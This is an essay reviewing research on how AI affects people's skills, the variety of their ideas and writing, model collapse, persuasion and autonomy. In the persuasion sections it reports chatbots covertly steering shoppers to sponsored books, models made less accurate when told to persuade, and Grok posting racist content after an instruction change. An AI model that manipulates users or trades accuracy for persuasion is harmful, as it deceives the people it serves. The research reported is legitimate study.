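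Researchers could test whether people learn more by working on a problem before or after they see an AI solution. Everyone would get the same problem and ten minutes to spend on it. Half would work alone for five minutes and then study the AI solution, while the other half would do the reverse. A week later, both groups would take the same test without AI. Including beginners and advanced students would show whether the best order depends on what people already know.

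### Do people lose skills they already have?

The most worrying evidence about trained professionals comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors at several centres performed without AI, before and after those centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. The decline would be serious if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison with centres that never introduced AI, and the doctors may have seen different patients or been under more time pressure. Doctors who had grown used to the software's help may also have paid less attention without it, a problem that better habits could fix without retraining.

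Other studies that follow people over time use less direct measures. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and describes "skill erosion", but its evidence is how confident they were that they could solve and check problems. Someone who has seen AI make subtle mistakes might become less confident because their judgement has improved.

There is currently a strong case that students learn less when they let AI do their practice, but only a weak one that AI use causes anyone a lasting loss of ability. Experts are partly protected because they already know enough to check an answer, but Singh and Guan note that experts also need practice to keep their skills.

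To study lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to start with people who can already do a task and test them before they begin using AI for it. They would then randomly assign some to use AI freely for a year and others to keep doing a fixed share of the work alone. Everyone would take tests without AI every few months, with a reward for correct answers so that a lack of effort wasn't mistaken for a lack of skill.

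The study would also need far more people than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need 392 people per group, or about 520 if a quarter drop out. With 18 per group, as in the EEG study, they could reliably detect only differences of more than 0.9 standard deviations, far larger than most of the effects these experiments found.

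Finally, both groups would need to work without AI for several weeks and then take a last test. *AI as Teammate* suggests restoring the missing practice as the obvious remedy for de-skilling. If the people who had used AI freely caught up in those weeks, their skills had only weakened from lack of practice. If they stayed behind despite the practice, that would be the first good evidence of a lasting loss.

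## Whether shared models make people think alike

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what different people write, think or decide, so it doesn't show up in any one person's work. A student who writes a better essay with ChatGPT still benefits, even if thousands of others have written much the same essay. There is good evidence that people often produce more similar texts when they take ideas or wording from a chatbot, but much less evidence that they come to think alike.

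Suppose a hundred parents write to a school about its phone ban. Without help, most parents might make only one or two points, but the hundred letters together might raise thirty. If all the parents ask the same chatbot for help, each letter might make four good points, and nearly all the letters might make the same four. Each letter would be better, but the school would learn less from reading them all.

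The best-known evidence of this trade-off is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports that writers in the experiment who received ideas from a language model did better individually, but their work became more similar.

### How similar chatbots' answers are

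In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and values near 0 mean they have little in common.

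When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but this is a rough baseline because most of those pairs came from different requests. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their 1,250 answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

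These figures compare models only with one another. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using 195 New York Times debates for which people had written 1,039 short essays. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of those from five leading models. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, a position argued by only two of the nine people.

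The newspaper invited its writers, and editors usually look for contributors who disagree, so a random group of people would probably have repeated one another more. Users can also ask models for variety. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were unique. But a typical model still came up with only about half of the arguments people had made.

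### Where the similarity comes from

Many researchers blame the lack of variety in models' output on the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) lists several studies in which models became less varied or less creative after this training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the problem to pre-training.

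Researchers tested two families of open models after each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Further training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers made them only slightly more similar.

Fortier and colleagues then took a base model, which has had only pre-training, and trained it on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to answer a request for a metaphor, but none used the five topics tested. The model still settled on one dominant image for four of the five. Adding one example with an image that was already dominant made that image more common. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model picked up the comparison only after five to seven copies of the example.

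The researchers could also make a base model favour one answer without further training. When Llama 3.1 continued the words "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its responses.

Both explanations can be partly right. A base model already seems to favour certain outputs, but it does so strongly only when the text looks like an assistant's reply. Later training makes the model reply as an assistant every time, so users see less variety even if the tendency came from pre-training. The evidence for this comes mostly from metaphors generated by small models.

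### Measuring variety

To measure how varied a set of texts is, researchers often use mean pairwise distance. The distance between two texts is 1 minus their similarity s, and the mean covers every pair among the n texts:

D = [sum of (1 − s) over all pairs] / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose three parents each write a short essay about the phone ban. The first writes about lost lesson time and bullying, the second about bullying and children with diabetes, and the third about the cost of lockers and safety on the way home. To keep the arithmetic simple, describe each essay's wording by its five most characteristic phrases and its ideas by its two points. The similarity of two essays is then the share of phrases, or of points, that they have in common. Each parent asks a chatbot to polish the wording and leave the points alone:

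| Distance between | Wording before | Wording after | Ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Essays 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Essays 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.83 |

The essays now share most of their phrases, but the parents disagree as much as they did before. A researcher who measured only the wording would find that variety had fallen by about 70%, and might wrongly conclude that the parents now think alike. The same measure could also miss a real convergence of ideas, if three essays made the same two points in completely different words. Embeddings capture ideas better than word counts do, but style affects them as well, so a fall in embedding distance doesn't show whether the ideas or the wording converged.

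### How variety changes as more people use AI

Mean distance also depends on how many people use AI. If a share x of a population uses it, two people picked at random both use it with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x). Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, therefore write the variety of the whole population as

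D(x) = (1 − x)²Dₚ + x²Dₐ + 2x(1 − x)Dₘ

Here Dₚ is the average distance between two people working alone, Dₐ the distance between two AI users, and Dₘ the distance between an AI user and someone working alone. Suppose these are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. Variety is 0.80 when no one uses AI and rises to about 0.82 when a sixth of people do, because the first users' texts are unlike everyone else's. It then falls to 0.75 when half of people use AI and to 0.40 when everyone does. A small trial could therefore find that AI adds variety even if universal use would greatly reduce it.

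Nguyen and colleagues estimated such curves from short stories and scientific hypotheses, with 50 texts for each task and way of working. Copying the AI's text gave the highest quality for the least effort, but also the steepest loss of variety. People who edited an AI draft, or had the AI finish their own, kept more variety than those who copied but less than those who worked alone. Using five models and a range of personas instead of one model increased variety in most cases. The researchers simulated the spread of AI by mixing texts from separate groups, so the curves don't account for any influence AI users might have on people who don't use it.

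### The case that people are becoming more alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that language models are narrowing people's language, perspectives and reasoning. On language, they cite research that found it was harder to predict an author's politics, personality, gender or age from posts, news articles and personal essays after models had polished them. On perspectives, they cite studies in which a model's answers to questions about values varied much less than people's and were closest to those of Western, educated societies.

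A more speculative argument concerns memory. When people recall an event together, they tend to better remember the details that someone mentions and forget the rest. Sourati and colleagues suggest that chatbots could have this effect on millions of people at once by reminding them all of the same things.

They also expect AI to affect people who never use it. Sourati told USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, that if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way, he "would feel a pressure to align with them" because their way would seem more credible or acceptable. For example, someone who writes their own job applications might copy the smooth style of other applicants' AI-written letters to avoid seeming careless. This is plausible, but so far only a prediction.

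The weakest part of the case is the inference from how people write to how they think. Much of the evidence covers what models write, or what people write with a model's help. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tracked changes in people's reasoning over years of use. To show that people think more alike, researchers would have to test them again without the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Yiyong Zhou and colleagues (2026) that did something like this and found that the similarity persisted after people lost their AI assistance. That result is more worrying than similar essays, but it comes from a single study.

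Some convergence is also useful because, as Sourati and colleagues accept, a shared standard makes it easier to communicate and coordinate. Variety matters most when a group is working on a problem nobody has solved yet, because people who approach it differently are less likely to miss the same things.

### More similar code, but no clear change in approach

Computer code makes it easier to separate expression from ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 submissions made between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people write code to solve the same data problem.

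The choice of random seed shows how far code can converge. Programmers often set this number to make a program's random steps repeatable. Its value rarely matters, and many have long chosen 42 as a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used this number, and the share was slowly rising. By May 2026 it was 92%.

Burtch then hid the seeds and compared whole submissions by their literal code and by an embedding intended to capture what the code does. To check these two measures, Burtch wrote 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. Programs with the same method but different names were 0.75 apart in literal code and only 0.03 apart in approach. Programs with different methods but the same names were 0.10 apart in literal code and 0.27 apart in approach. The measures therefore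 separate differences in literal code from differences in approach well, at least in tidy examples.

Burtch found that after ChatGPT's release, submissions to the same competition became more alike in their literal code, with no significant change in approach. The same pattern held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners who rely on AI doesn't explain it.

The finding that approaches did not converge is uncertain. Relative to the earlier trend, distance in literal code fell by 0.0017 a month. The estimated fall for approach was 0.0007 a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so Burtch can't rule out that approaches converged as fast as the code did. On a second measure, which counts how many independent ways the submissions differ, approaches became slightly more varied if anything. But approaches were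 somewhat more similar in competitions with more signs of AI use. For every ten-point increase in the share of AI-associated submissions, distance was 0.017 lower in literal code and 0.009 lower in approach.

Kaggle is also a favourable place to look for variety, because contestants win by beating everyone else. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two randomized trials in which people moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they worked, recovering much but not all of the lost variety. People who only need a working program have less reason to move away from those suggestions.

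### AI ideas that made people's ideas more varied

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found that AI can increase the variety of people's ideas. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. Some sets came only from earlier participants, while others included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. Each answer then became an example for the next people in the same chain of 20.

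Ideas grew more similar in chains without AI, as people picked up on what others had written. This didn't happen in chains with many AI ideas, where the ideas as a whole were moderately more varied than without AI. They were no more creative, according to a model trained to predict human ratings of originality. Labelling AI ideas as such made little difference.

This is more compatible with Doshi and Hauser than it seems. The comparison was with people who were already influencing one another, and the AI ideas gave them something new to react to. Participants also saw several ideas they hadn't asked for and then had to write their own, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an answer can simply accept it. The chatbot was ChatGPT-3.5, now very old, and a newer model's ideas might be more appealing to copy or more useful as a starting point.

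The effect of AI on the variety of people's ideas therefore depends on what it replaces. A chatbot may widen the range of ideas in a meeting where everyone is repeating the manager's, but narrow it in a class where thirty students would otherwise have worked separately.

### Do people's ideas stay varied if they choose them?

Burtch attributes the Kaggle results to what people delegate. A contestant might tell a coding assistant which algorithm to use, but not which random seed to use or how to load the data. The contestants' own choices should then stay varied, while the choices they leave to the model converge on its defaults.

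The details of the code fit this explanation. Variable names, library names and routine operations became more alike, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. But Burtch didn't see what contestants had asked for, so this is an interpretation. It could also become circular if researchers treated convergence as evidence that people had delegated a choice.

Dong and Yakura avoided this problem by deciding in advance what the AI would do. They asked 644 people to invent and explain metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some received five AI-generated metaphors with explanations, and some wrote their own metaphor before AI suggested explanations for it. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others, with higher scores meaning less variety. Among native English speakers, the average score was 0.421 without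 AI, 0.457 with AI-generated metaphors and 0.426 when AI only suggested explanations. When they measured metaphors and explanations together, the responses within each AI group were more alike than those in the group without AI.

This is good evidence that people's ideas converge when AI supplies them. It is weaker evidence that people's own ideas stay varied, because the AI in the third group couldn't change the metaphors. That group did almost the same task as people without AI, so their metaphors were unlikely to be much more alike. A real chatbot asked to improve a text may also change its argument, as some chatbots did when they edited students' essays.

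People may also have a personal reason to get ideas from AI, because the writer gets a better metaphor while the whole group shares the loss of variety. Independent raters who didn't know which metaphors involved AI judged native speakers' metaphors to be more original when AI had supplied ideas.

Kim and colleagues had models write essays using a human writer's main argument, background and tone, but left the supporting reasons to the model. The models' reasons were still less varied than people's. Someone who tells a chatbot which side to argue may therefore keep their own opinion but defend it with the same reasons as everyone else.

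Nguyen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Burtch's explanation. When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text, the texts were more varied than when people supplied ideas and AI wrote. For scientific hypotheses, they were even more varied than those of people working alone. This may be partly because the measure covered whole texts, so the AI's wording could make different human ideas look alike. People could also ask for new ideas and develop them in their own way. Burtch's explanation works better if it distinguishes using an AI idea as a starting point from leaving the choice to AI.

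A direct test would give programmers the same problem and randomly assign which parts they control. Half would choose the algorithm and leave the data handling to AI, and the other half would do the reverse. If Burtch is right, data handling should converge in the first group and algorithms in the second. Even then, this division of work could change, because people who trust a model's judgement may let it choose the approach as well. Burtch expects approaches to converge more when they do.

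### When AI-shaped text trains the next model

In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, Morteza Dehghani, one of Sourati's co-authors, describes a feedback loop. People rely on AI, its output becomes part of shared knowledge, and companies train new models on that material. If each new model is a little narrower than the last, the thinking of people who learn from it could narrow too.

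Laboratory experiments support one part of this loop. Fortier and colleagues cite research, including a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated text gradually lost their rarer outputs, an effect called model collapse. Sampling partly explains this. If an argument appears in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on that sample may never produce the argument, so later samples of its output won't contain it, though adding fresh human text to the training data can restore it.

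The corresponding worry about people is knowledge collapse, in which rare knowledge falls out of use because people get their information through AI that leaves it out. Model collapse doesn't necessarily lead to knowledge collapse, because people also learn from books, experience and one another.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of the loop for writing style. Each writer has a preferred style r and is pulled towards the chatbot's style q with strength λ, so their style eventually settles at

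p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Suppose three writers would naturally use formal wording in 20%, 50% and 80% of their sentences, and λ is 0.5. If the chatbot always uses it in 90%, they end up at 55%, 70% and 85%. If the company instead keeps retraining the chatbot on the writers' text, giving each equal weight, the chatbot settles at 50% and the writers at 35%, 50% and 65%. In both cases, the gap between the most and least formal writer shrinks from 60 points to 30, so the retraining changes which style the writers move towards but not how much the gap between them narrows.

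This result is mild because the equations assume that the chatbot copies the writers' average perfectly, whereas real models can lose rare features. They also assume that a writer's preferences never change. If people came to prefer the style they had been using, the 30-point gap would halve each time their preferences caught up. Thejaswi and colleagues find that a personalized chatbot, which learns partly from its own user, can preserve lasting differences between writers. Their study covers only style and uses simulated data.

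Outside simulations and laboratories, researchers have observed only parts of the loop. A good deal of recent web text shows signs of AI authorship, and developers train models on text from the web. Researchers have not yet established that this has made newer chatbots' output narrower, or that people's ideas have narrowed as a result. Developers can also interrupt the loop, since they choose the training data and methods. GPT-5, for example, no longer overuses "delve". But developers may never notice that a rare argument has gone missing, because that is harder to spot and correct than an overused word.

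## How AI compares with teachers, books and mass media

Textbooks and television gave millions of people the same words and ideas long before chatbots existed. On the continuity view, generative AI is the latest of these technologies and differs from them mainly in degree. On the discontinuity view, a chatbot is a new kind of influence because it talks privately with each user, writes a new text every time and belongs to one of a few companies. No earlier source combined all of a chatbot's features, though almost every one of them has a precedent.

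### An old complaint about writing

Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, contains what may be the best-known attack on a new medium. Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that people who relied on writing would stop using their memories, and that those who read widely without a teacher would seem wise without being so. Teachers now have a similar worry about students who hand in excellent homework and then fail the exam.

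Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since hardly anyone today can recite a long epic as performers in oral cultures could. Writing was still worth having. People often mention this story to suggest that worries about AI are equally foolish, but someone can correctly predict a loss and still misjudge whether it outweighs the benefits.

Socrates also complained that a text can't answer questions and only repeats the same words, whether or not the reader understands them. A chatbot can explain an answer and adjust it to the reader, but Socrates might still have objected, because he wanted the answers to come from someone who knew the subject.

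### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make the fullest case for continuity between AI and earlier technologies. One of them, Shalizi (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing, printing and sound recording do. Language models do this by summarizing and reorganizing what people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the people who rated the model's answers.

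Farrell and colleagues don't mean the comparison with print to be reassuring. Print helped spread the ideas behind the French Revolution, and they think large models could also transform societies. They point out that editors, peer review and libel law eventually limited some of print's harms, but only because people worked hard to create these safeguards.

Their weakest claim is that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the same work, calls it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making. The proofs that AI produced in autumn 2026 make it hard to believe that models only rearrange what people have already written. But the comparison with earlier media doesn't depend on this claim, because a chatbot could be an intelligent agent and still pass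 on culture, as a teacher does.

### Five differences between the sources

Communications of the ACM describes language models as "more personal and intimate" than technologies such as the printing press. That is true of print, but less obviously true of a good teacher. It helps to compare the sources one feature at a time:

| | Teacher | Book | Television | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
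| Who chooses the content? | The teacher, within a curriculum | Author and publisher | Producers and editors | Website owners and the company that ranks them | The user's question and the company's model |
| Can people see what others receive? | Within a class | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Does it answer back? | Yes | No | No | Only with new results | Yes |
| How many independent voices? | Millions | Millions | A few to hundreds | Millions of sites, few search companies | Few leading companies |
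| Who can change it for everyone? | Nobody quickly | Nobody, once people own copies | The broadcaster, in public view | The search company | The company, often unseen |

Some mass media have also had few providers. Until 1955, for example, British viewers had only one television broadcaster. But they all saw the same programmes, so a critic could describe a biased one and other viewers would know what the critic meant. A private tutor talks with pupils one at a time and adapts to each, but reaches only a few, and other tutors have other opinions. A popular chatbot talks with each user privately, as a tutor does, but reaches as many people as a broadcaster.

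A slant is harder to find in a chatbot's answers than in a textbook. Parents can read a school's history textbook and complain about a chapter. If a chatbot gives a thousand pupils a slanted account of the same event, each pupil sees a slightly different text and nobody sees them all. Researchers can ask the chatbot about the same event, but they can't easily reproduce each pupil's wording and earlier conversations.

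### What a company can change

The company behind a chatbot can also change its answers for every user at once, though no company can alter a copy of an open model that someone has already downloaded. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) mentions Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts on the social network X after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. People noticed because the posts were public, and the same answers in private chats might have gone unnoticed for longer.

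A company's choices can also shape reference works. In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 17,790 articles in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, with their Wikipedia counterparts. Many matched closely, but those that diverged from Wikipedia showed a shift to the right.

Shu and colleagues tested how much such a slant matters to readers. They gave 1,912 Americans factually accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike and a 1968 student protest, then asked about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), these were the average opinions:

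| Source of the summaries | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Without any instruction to persuade, GPT-4o shifted readers' opinions by only 0.14 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia. The gap between the liberal and conservative versions was three times as large, which roughly indicates how far a company could shift opinions by changing the instructions. The experiment covered two events and measured opinions straight after reading. Daniel Karell, its senior author, told Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that the effects could compound for frequent users, but a single-session experiment can't show whether they do.

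The same team found in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. If AI summaries are easier to learn from, they could help people remember accurate facts, even when the selection of those facts is slanted.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) directly compared a chatbot with a search engine for shopping. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time.

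| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, placed near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference when they replaced the search engine with a chatbot, but a very large one when they instructed the chatbot to sell. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias, and the labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. This supports the discontinuity view in one respect, because a list of search results can't argue for a book. However, a shop assistant can, and the study didn't compare the chatbot with one.

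### Conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. Others read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations were more persuasive than messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Conversations shifted opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and messages by roughly 7.

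Some of this advantage may come from quantity. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about one minute. To separate the effect of quantity from that of interaction, researchers could give another group the transcript of someone else's conversation. If the transcript worked just as well, a long article might too, and being able to reply would matter less than it seems.

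Giving models information about a person, such as their initial opinion, age and party, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Models without this information could still respond to whatever the person typed. The result therefore counts against worries that personal data makes AI much more persuasive, but it does not test whether a source persuades better when it can answer objections.

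The most persuasive strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Telling a model to do this made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

### Chatbots against people

According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, an older analysis of 121 experiments found that AI and people were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. Newer models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with AI or human persuaders, without being told which. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders in most of the human groups.

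| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. It increased the amount people donated from a £1 bonus by about 21p per person, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

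AI's lead in changing opinions seems to come mostly from speed. It sent 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

That makes the result less relevant to teachers. In a typical conversation, which lasted 14 minutes, the AI wrote six or seven replies averaging 294 words, or about 1,900 words in total. A lecturer speaking at 150 words a minute would say about 2,100 in the same time. The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they had to type, unlike a lecturer, although few lecturers could improvise as many relevant facts. The persuaders were also strangers, and people may give more weight to a teacher or friend they trust.

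### Chatbots against videos and advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with video. In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked with Claude about college fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported lower fees, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video moved them by 0.35. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a chatbot.

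These chatbots may have been less persuasive than they could have been. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on door-to-door canvassing, with an emphasis on listening and rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions of this kind worked worse than telling a model to be persuasive, and much worse than telling it to give facts. A current model with better instructions might well beat an advertisement, but these experiments don't show that it would.

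A campaign also has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. But it is much easier for campaigns to show millions of people an advertisement than to get millions to discuss politics with a machine. A company whose chatbot people already use every day wouldn't have this problem.

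AI's influence doesn't clearly last longer, either. Five weeks after the first experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the teacher's remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, most of AI's effect faded within months, leaving it only 1.5 points ahead.

### Do people absorb more bias from AI?

People might pick up mistakes more easily from AI than from one another. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Because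 the answers were inconsistent, the classifier could predict them better by exaggerating their slight bias toward "more sad".

New participants judged a set, saw the AI classifier's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs 33% of the time, compared with 11% when the other answer came from a person. Their first answers to new sets also changed. They chose "more sad" 50% of the time before they saw the AI's answers and 61% of the time by the last of six rounds. First answers hardly changed among people who saw other people's answers.

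This doesn't yet show that people trust AI too much, because the classifier was more biased than the people and so gave participants more bias to learn. Glickman and Sharot therefore also swapped the labels in two further groups:

| Average rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points | Told the answers came from AI | Told they came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answers | 6.4 | 3.9 |
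| People's answers | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The classifier's answers had a larger effect under either label. The AI label seems to have added to the effect too, but that is less certain. It clearly affected how fast the bias grew, but its effect on the overall average could have been due to chance. Each group had only 50 people, the AI was not a chatbot, and nobody tested whether the bias lasted.

Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learn quickly from AI partly because its answers are more consistent than those of a group of people. This would apply to books as well, since a textbook with a steady bias is consistent in the same way. Consistency can also help, since in another task an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

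In one experiment, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they picked a white man as the probable manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The comparison group saw abstract patterns, so equally unrepresentative photographs in a magazine might have had the same effect.

The AI label seems to matter less in politics, where people may care more about which side a source is on than about whether it is a machine. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI, and *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for written messages. But in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people read that its training data favoured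 the other party.

### How much of a person's influences could be AI?

The experiments show that a chatbot can out-argue skilled people in typed conversation and that the instructions it is given can change what its users choose. A slant may plausibly survive longer in these conversations than on television because they are private, but this has not been tested. Nobody appears to have measured how much of what shapes a person comes from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves open even the simpler question of how often AI replaces other attempts to persuade people.

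The share is also hard to define. Suppose a friend and a chatbot each give Ana the same convincing argument. Either one alone would have changed her mind, so by the counterfactual definition neither made a difference, although together they did. If she had needed both, each would have been responsible for the whole change. The shares don't add up to 100% in either case. It is also unclear whether the chatbot or the newspaper gets the credit when a chatbot passes on a newspaper's argument.

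A share of exposure is easier to estimate. Suppose that someone takes in 30,000 words a day and that 1,500 of them, or 5%, come from a chatbot. If each of those words had 50% more effect than other words, roughly the advantage of conversation over a written message, AI's share of the total would be

1.5 × 5 / (1.5 × 5 + 95) ≈ 7%

If the person read twice as much chatbot text, the share would be about 14%. This example is only illustrative, but it shows why the amount of use may matter more than how persuasive each answer is. AI's direct share must be small for the many adults who rarely or never use chatbots.

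AI can strongly influence a single decision even when its average influence is small. Someone who hears from family, colleagues and television all day may ask only a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a pain, so nearly all the advice they receive on that question comes from AI.

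## Whether a belief shaped by AI is still one's own

A decision can rest almost entirely on a chatbot's advice and still be a person's own, if they asked for the advice and understood it. It is harder to say whether an opinion is theirs when AI shaped it without their noticing. Personal autonomy means governing oneself by one's own beliefs and motives, and philosophers disagree about what makes a belief or motive one's own.

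### Everyone's ideas come from somewhere

A common reply to worries about AI is that nobody's ideas are wholly their own. Children learn a language, a morality and often a religion before they can judge any of them. Even the self that later does the judging is "the product both of outside influences and an earlier self", as the philosopher Joel Feinberg puts it in a passage quoted by Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*. The reply amounts to a short argument:

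1. Every belief has causes outside the person who holds it.
2. Some beliefs are nevertheless people's own.
3. So an outside cause is not enough to stop a belief from being someone's own.

Outside influences shaped people's beliefs long before AI. If that alone made a belief someone else's, nobody would have had any autonomy for AI to threaten. This is a good argument against the simplest worry about AI, that its influence alone makes a belief no longer one's own.

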